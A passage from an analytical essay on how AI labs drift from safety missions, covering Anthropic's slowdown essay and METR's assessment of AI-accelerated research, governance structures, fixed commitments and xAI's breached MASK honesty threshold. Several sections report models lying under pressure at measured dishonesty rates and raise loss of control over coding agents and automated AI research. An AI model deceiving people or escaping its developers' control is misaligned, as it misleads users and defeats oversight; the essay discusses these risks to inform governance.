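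OpenAI also published figures on how its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It urged rivals to do the same so that the industry could measure its own pace. Altman told a conference that more caution was needed now, and NPR reports that he had put off OpenAI's stock market listing. These are signs of a changed attitude, but so far none of them binds the company.

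### Amodei's essay and METR's measurement

Anthropic's attempt to slow down began with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei published on 12 September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He wanted independent evaluators inside the leading labs, and coordination between companies and between countries. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia did not.

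A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down if it doesn't slow down itself. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October and concluded that Anthropic would let evaluators in even if other companies didn't, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

Meanwhile, METR spent eleven weeks, ending in late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 members of staff. It concluded, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores, one of its main pieces of evidence, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic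 on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the founder who oversees the RSP, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a good one for a safety-motivated lab, but a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

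The finding has weaknesses unrelated to secrecy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. But METR also thinks benchmark scores have sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world capabilities.

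Faster progress alone is not drift. Anthropic has always said that it needs frontier models, and a lab can speed up without becoming careless if its safety work speeds up equally. But Amodei's essay depends on the claim that safety work across the industry was falling behind. If he was right and Anthropic was no exception, his company was adding to the same gap between progress and safety work that he asked others to close.

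Anthropic's candour is also in question, because in August it gave the public a firmer answer than it had. It said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, the threshold at which the RSP treats AI research by AI as a serious danger. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it had told METR about its doubts, and it believed its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

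McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the RSP. No separate report seems to have appeared by the end of November, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found part of the answer in an amended prospectus of 10 November. Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

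### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second part of the essay. This time he announced steps that the company had taken alone:

- Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's aims match its developers').
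- It was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.
- It would keep each new model that advances the frontier out of research on more capable models for 14 days, though not out of safety research.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the six-week training delay, and that he would extend it if the work was unfinished in January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab.

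The evidence for a recovery is stronger here than it was for OpenAI. Anthropic delayed without a new accident to prompt it, in a close race, while Google was releasing one new model after another. Version 3.0 of the RSP did not specifically commit the company to delay in such a race, so its conduct was stricter than its written policy, which is unusual among AI labs. The delay also fits the plan Rodriguez described, to have stronger protection against theft in place by the time the company reached its research threshold.

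Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more sceptical. No outsider saw the original schedule, none will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. It had released Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so the products that bring in revenue came out on time. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and that Anthropic probably did delay something.

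Even a wholly sincere delay is small compared with the speed-up. At twice the old pace, 52 weeks of work produce 104 weeks of progress. If all progress stopped for six weeks, which is more than a delay to one training run would do, the other 46 weeks would still produce 92. That is almost 1.8 times the old pace, or about 1.15 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.65 at the top. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200 and chooses 90, which is still 50% faster than before.

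The 14-day rule is modest for a similar reason. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If new models keep coming every month or two, two weeks is a fraction of the time each one spends as the company's best. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require might be longer than that. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker, objects that such a law would let the established labs write rules that keep newcomers out.

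Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 looks like a partial recovery, though outsiders cannot yet verify it. If the safeguards are not ready in January and Anthropic waits longer while its rivals release new models, the sceptical reading will be much harder to maintain.

### Governance and the yearly chances

Founders can't choose how far their lab will drift, but they can set up institutions that change the yearly chances. The next table shows the effect of changing each chance in the three-state model by five percentage points, one at a time.

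| Change | Loyal after ten years | Partly drifted | Abandoned | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 39% | 32% | −0.2 |
| First slips fall from 15% to 10% a year | 43% | 33% | 24% | +2.0 |
| Recovery rises from 5% to 10% | 37% | 34% | 29% | +0.8 |
| Abandonment from partial drift falls from 10% to 5% | 31% | 51% | 18% | +1.3 |

Preventing first slips helps most, because a lab that slips early is exposed to further decline for years. One way to prevent them is to set fixed lines, which are commitments whose breach counts as failure whatever its size. But for a lab that has already slipped, a lower chance of first slips does nothing in the first year, while either of the other two changes raises the lab's expected value by half a unit.

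Anthropic has made the most elaborate attempt to build such institutions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a special share that lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to use those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

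Public shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to overturn the mission, however much of the company they buy. They can still influence the company by selling their shares, because a fall in the share price would hurt employees and founders financially.

The trust is best suited to rescuing a lab that has started to drift. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and has to work through the directors it appoints. Those directors may not notice a slow decline. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It has also been slow to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026. With three directors on each side, the chief executive had the casting vote.

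Founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust, which NPR reports takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees' control.

How much protection the unanimity requirement gives depends on how independently the seven founders decide. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to dissolve the trust, all seven would agree only 48% of the time. If they nearly always think alike, the figure is close to 90%. The founders have worked together since they were at OpenAI, and none has left. That makes drift through a quarrel less likely, but it also means their seven consents protect the trust less than seven separate safeguards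 would.

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some further freedom. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. He says directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

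But Anthropic is allowed, not required, to put safety first. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the real test would come when that benefit became costly. The few listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, offer little precedent because they are far smaller than Anthropic and do not claim that their products could end human civilisation.

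Anthropic listed on 19 November, raised a record $81.3 billion and ended its first day worth $1.75 trillion. At the opening ceremony, Amodei responded to doubters by promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's models were safe. He said that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" and argued that the new money made this easier. It may well do so for some years, since the company has less need to please the next investor. But the promise is weak evidence of what he will do, because a chief executive would make it on the day of a listing whether or not he would later keep it.

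KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust will then matter more, because the founders' votes will no longer limit shareholders' influence over the company.

### The option to stop or leave

Many founders take comfort in being able to close the lab if it goes wrong, and this option is valuable. In the earlier binary example, the entry cost was 3 units, so a lab that closes in time is worth about −3, while one that abandons its mission and stays open is worth −10. If the founders close the lab whenever it abandons its mission, they save 7 units in 32% of cases, which raises the expected value in the tenth year from −0.2 to +2.0.

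That assumes the founders notice the abandonment, still object to it and still have the power to act. A sudden betrayal, such as a new owner dismissing the whole safety staff, would at least be easy to notice. When drift is gradual, no single event makes the abandonment obvious. Each year the founders compare the lab with what it was the year before, and the change looks too small to justify destroying their life's work.

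They may even be right each time. In the model, a partly drifted lab is worth 0 and closing it is worth −3, so closing would be a loss. If they let the lab continue for five years, its expected value falls to −2.4, which is still slightly better than closing. By the time closing is clearly right, the people deciding have spent years explaining why the lab should stay open. If they close it in only 30% of the cases where they should, the option to close adds about 0.7 units instead of 2.2.

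Closing a large lab may also achieve less than closing a small one, because the large lab's researchers would find work at rivals within weeks and other customers would take its chips. A value of −3 is plausible for a lab that shuts after two years but optimistic for one with thousands of employees and a trillion-dollar valuation.

A founder who cannot persuade the others to stop can resign alone. A resignation may warn the public, as Coxon's did, but it also removes a vote. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special share. Suppose four of the seven want directors who will insist on longer testing and three do not. If one of the four resigns in protest, the majority becomes a three-to-three tie. Founders who stay can also refuse to dissolve the trust. A founder worried about slow drift therefore has a good reason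 to stay another year, and will probably have the same reason the year after.

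## The case for treating some commitments as all or nothing

A founder who finds a reason to stay every year could decide in advance what would make them leave. They would choose a few commitments to treat as either kept or broken, which brings back the binary model for part of the lab's conduct. The case for doing this holds even if drift comes in many degrees, because it rests mainly on how people behave when they judge their own conduct and on what other people can rely on.

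### Small steps

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, Chris Painter, the director of METR, called the change understandable and praised the plan for more open risk reports. But he also feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. In the old story, a frog in slowly heated water never notices when it should jump out, and founders who judge each year against the one before have the same trouble.

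Suppose a lab tests its models for twelve weeks before release and cuts the time by 10% every year. Its directors have agreed to object to any cut of more than 15%. No single cut is that large, so they never object, and after ten years testing takes just over four weeks.

The directors mistakenly compared each year only with the one before. If they had compared it with the original twelve weeks, they would have objected in the second year, when the total cut reached 19%. A graded standard can therefore show failure however small the steps are, as long as somebody keeps the original baseline.

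But a lab with a baseline still has to decide where to stop. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person wearing a device that causes pain. Each turn of its dial adds too little pain to feel and pays $10,000, and the wearer can never turn it back. Every turn seems worth taking, yet the wearer ends up in such agony that they would return all the money to go back to zero. Although they can read the dial, no single turn is clearly the one to refuse, so they do better to pick a stopping point beforehand and keep to it, even though one more turn will look harmless when they get there.

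Some stopping points are easier to hold to than others. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they could not communicate with, and many chose Grand Central Station. It was a good choice mainly because each person could expect the other to think of it. Such a choice is now called a Schelling point. "No release without an outside test" could be one for a lab's staff, because everyone would notice the first release that broke the rule and expect their colleagues to notice too. A minimum of seven and a half weeks of testing would work less well, since few people would resign over a cut to seven.

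The slippery-slope argument can also rule out honest revision, which proceeds by small steps too. The argument requires evidence that one concession makes the next more likely, for example because the staff who objected to the first have left. If a lab can relax a rule and later tighten it, a fixed line may only prevent useful changes.

### Motivated reasoning

Founders with shares and status to protect will tend to place themselves low on any scale of drift. If a lab has ten commitments and deserves five out of ten on each, its drift is 0.5. If its founders add a point and a half to every score, nobody can show that any one score is dishonest, but the drift falls to 0.35 and the lab's value rises from 0 to +3 on the straight-line value function used earlier.

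The defence that a lab is "still better than the next one" is even more flexible. Eight of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index could use it because each ranks above at least one other, and the ninth could compare itself with a future competitor. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a similar habit among people working on AI safety. They can imagine so many possible futures and alternative pasts that anyone can find one in which their own work helped.

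The essay's main example is the overhang argument, which safety researchers used to defend speeding up investment, algorithmic progress and public understanding of AI. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit progress. If someone has a safety argument for accelerating each input, no input is left to limit progress. Founders have the same freedom to choose a convenient assumption when they compare themselves with whoever would have taken their place.

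In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on the teams preparing for AI smarter than people, proposes two safeguards for decisions that risk disaster. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part, and he doubts that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers. He also wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin, and suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify the risk but ten times might.

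In the straight-line example, the expected gain is 3.75 units and the expected loss is 1.5, for a net value of +2.25. The gain is 2.5 times the loss, so a founder who required a tenfold margin would not start the lab. A margin that wide protects against a lot of self-deception, but it might also stop every scrupulous founder and leave the field to people who never do the calculation.

Fixed lines don't remove the bias either, because people can deceive themselves about whether they have crossed one. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky said Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, when a slightly different reading of a test decides whether a company loses months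 of sales, an all-or-nothing rule makes self-deception more tempting than a graded one would. Fixed lines best protect founders from self-deception when they concern facts that need little judgement, such as whether an outside group tested the model.

### Credibility

A promise can also influence people outside the lab, but only if they believe it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the company's old pause rule as a binary trigger, and quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, a precaution that would have failed if the crew had loosened the ropes a little each time he asked.

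Suppose a lab promises to delay a dangerous model, and a rival is deciding whether to delay its own. Compared with going ahead, the rival gains 4 units if both delay and loses 6 if it delays alone. If it thinks the lab will keep its promise with probability q, delaying is worth 4q − 6(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 60%. The rival will therefore delay if it is 65% confident in the promise, but not if it is 55% confident. A small loss of credibility can eliminate the promise's entire effect on the rival, just as a small loss of security can leave a model unprotected if a thief needs only one way in.

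Employees have a similar problem. If they joined because the lab seemed careful, they may never know if that stops being true. They would know if they had joined because of a specific promise, such as never to release an untested model, and the lab broke it.

But a strict promise is not always credible. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that scaling policies would be easy to discard once they became inconvenient, because the investors and chip suppliers behind expensive training runs would not accept lower returns. If the rival thinks the lab is 40% likely to keep a promise to pause indefinitely and 90% likely to keep a promise to wait two months, only the two-month promise will change the rival's behavior.

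A promise is more believable when whoever makes it would lose a lot by breaking it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation at the time, which was $730 billion. A founder who wants rivals to believe a promise would have to risk far more than the fine, for example by letting an outside body block a release.

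### Verification

Outsiders can more easily find out whether a lab published a safety report on release day than whether its drift has risen from 0.3 to 0.4. This advantage depends on the commitment being clearly worded. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a rating that appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour. According to Gallagher, the company replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

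Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project, which tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the old ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later said it had carried out additional checks. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The word "material" leaves a company room to argue, and outsiders could not see which model they were using. A numerical threshold ought to avoid the first problem.

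### xAI's honesty threshold

Elon Musk's company xAI set such a threshold. It is an imperfect stand-in for a safety-motivated lab because it describes its mission as understanding the universe, but its documents allow an unusually direct test of what happens to a numerical threshold. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated risk policy within three months, but the full version took six.

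In that version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before it could be deployed. MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a newly released model, almost 22 percentage points over the limit. xAI said the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and it did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework had no exception for coding models. In the card, xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the usual tests. Gallagher argues that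 the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, since it acts as well as talks.

xAI had left itself some room, however. At the end of the August framework, it said that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. On a plain reading the company broke its threshold, but it could claim that the threshold was never absolute. A line with an exception that the company itself can apply is not a fixed line, whatever number it contains.

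Even a precise threshold needs precise test conditions. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in its model catalogue, lists a dishonesty rate for another xAI model of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The same model can therefore fall on either side of the 50% threshold depending on one setting. Gallagher reports that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Two results just under 50% might mean that xAI worked on its models until they passed, as a threshold is meant to encourage, or that it chose favourable settings, or they might mean nothing.

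In December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the threshold word for word in a framework written to comply with SB 53. By the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) had removed the number and said that its final decisions reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then called the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

xAI also changed the grading, so that it no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This may well be an improvement, because an actor reading a villain's lines is not lying. But it means that nobody can compare Grok 4.5's rate of 0.67% with the earlier 71.9%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90% under the new grading, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5. Both figures are low, and the old limit of 50% would have caught neither, so a useful threshold would now have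 to be much stricter.

The case supports the verification argument, since anyone could find the breach by comparing two of xAI's own documents. It is weaker evidence that a clear line will restrain a company, because xAI released the model anyway and later removed the number. xAI does not say whether the law influenced the removal, but a law that punishes companies for breaking published promises gives them a reason to publish vaguer ones. Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which met SB 53's requirements with a separate document much thinner than its RSP.

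*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon after the August framework, argues that MASK, the benchmark used for the threshold, has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, the breach is better evidence of how xAI treats its promises than of how dangerous the model was.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Some readers will conclude that founders should forecast drift as a matter of degree, but decide in advance which events will make them resign, disclose a problem or close the lab. These are compatible because a forecast should use everything the founders know, while they have to keep a commitment despite arguments they will later find persuasive. Someone like Williams's chemist, who objects to the work itself, would not need such a list because they would not found the lab.

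Saunders prefers rules for much the same reason. He thinks choosing whatever action seems to have the best consequences ignores the ways a person may be misinformed, manipulated or influenced by colleagues. He therefore looks for principles that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong. His model is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the project to build an atomic bomb because Hitler might get one first, and resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not.

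One of Saunders's eight principles is that anyone in a race should write down the conditions for leaving it and plan how to leave. One such condition is a large lead over competitors. Another is a change in the racer or its competitors that makes its winning less valuable. A lab founded because it would be safer than its rivals would meet the second condition if it drifted until it was no safer than they were. He thinks shutting a lab down is unrealistic, and would instead have it stop making models more capable and work on products and reliability.

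The evidence needed before acting depends on the response. In the earlier example, a loyal lab was worth +10, an abandoned one −10 and a closed one −3. Leaving partial drift aside, closing is right only if the chance of abandonment is above 65%. Disclosure requires less evidence. If it sets a loyal lab back 1 unit through embarrassment and lost time, but prevents 4 units of harm from an abandoned one, it is worthwhile when the chance of abandonment is above 20%.

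Now suppose the founders put the chance of abandonment at 20%, and an event occurs that happens at 60% of abandoned labs and 10% of loyal ones. The chance rises to 60%, which justifies disclosure but not closure. An invented list might therefore look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The lab releases a model that failed one of its published safety tests | It publishes the result and its reasons within seven days |
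| Safety research gets less than 15% of the lab's computing power for two quarters in a row | An outside auditor publishes the share every quarter from then on |
| Managers punish an employee for reporting a danger to the board or a regulator | The founders resign and explain why, unless the board reverses the punishment within 30 days |
| Outside evaluators conclude that the lab cannot control its most capable model | The lab stops training more capable models and moves staff to safety and reliability |

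The founders would sign the list before taking outside money and give a copy to an independent organisation with permission to publish it. Any change would take effect a year after they announced it.

Getting such a list written can be hard even inside a lab that takes the danger seriously. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model with a "Critical" level of risk, which could endanger humanity as a whole. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. Almost anyone can imagine an exception, so people who wait until they can think of none will never commit to a limit. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment, and OpenAI agreed not to release models at the "High" or "Critical" level unless it could first reduce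 the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough.

### Where the list fails

Founders can usually rewrite their own list of commitments. Publishing it doesn't fully prevent this, because few people compare versions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention the removal of its promise to define safety levels in advance, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. The year's delay would stop founders from dropping a commitment in the week it began to constrain them, but not from loosening one they expected to become a constraint in two years.

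A line set early may also be in the wrong place. The founders cannot know which safety tests will matter in ten years, and a fixed 15% of computing power could be too little for a small lab or wasteful for a huge one. Correcting the line weakens the habit of treating it as fixed, but keeping it may mean closing a good lab over an obsolete rule. Triggers such as managers punishing people for reporting dangers should stay relevant longer than those tied to a particular benchmark.

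The list also doesn't cover conduct that barely complies with it. A lab could give safety research exactly 15% of its computing power, assign it the oldest chips and ignore its findings without setting off any trigger. Founders still need a graded measure to notice this.

Saunders's warning signs are hard to define as specific events. They include being denied information, losing influence, and seeing leaders make bad decisions that nobody corrects. He thinks the safest default for someone in that position is to leave. He left OpenAI after proposing changes and feeling ignored, and he says that many or all of those who had argued against releasing "Critical" models have since left too. Each may have been right to leave, but OpenAI lost people who would have opposed such a release.

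One OpenAI employee had planned to leave fairly quietly until he received a non-disparagement agreement. Under OpenAI's agreements, departing staff could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and OpenAI withdrew the agreements only after they became public. A promise to resign and explain why is worth little if an employment contract can forbid the explanation, so founders would need to protect the right to explain in every contract from the start, including their own.
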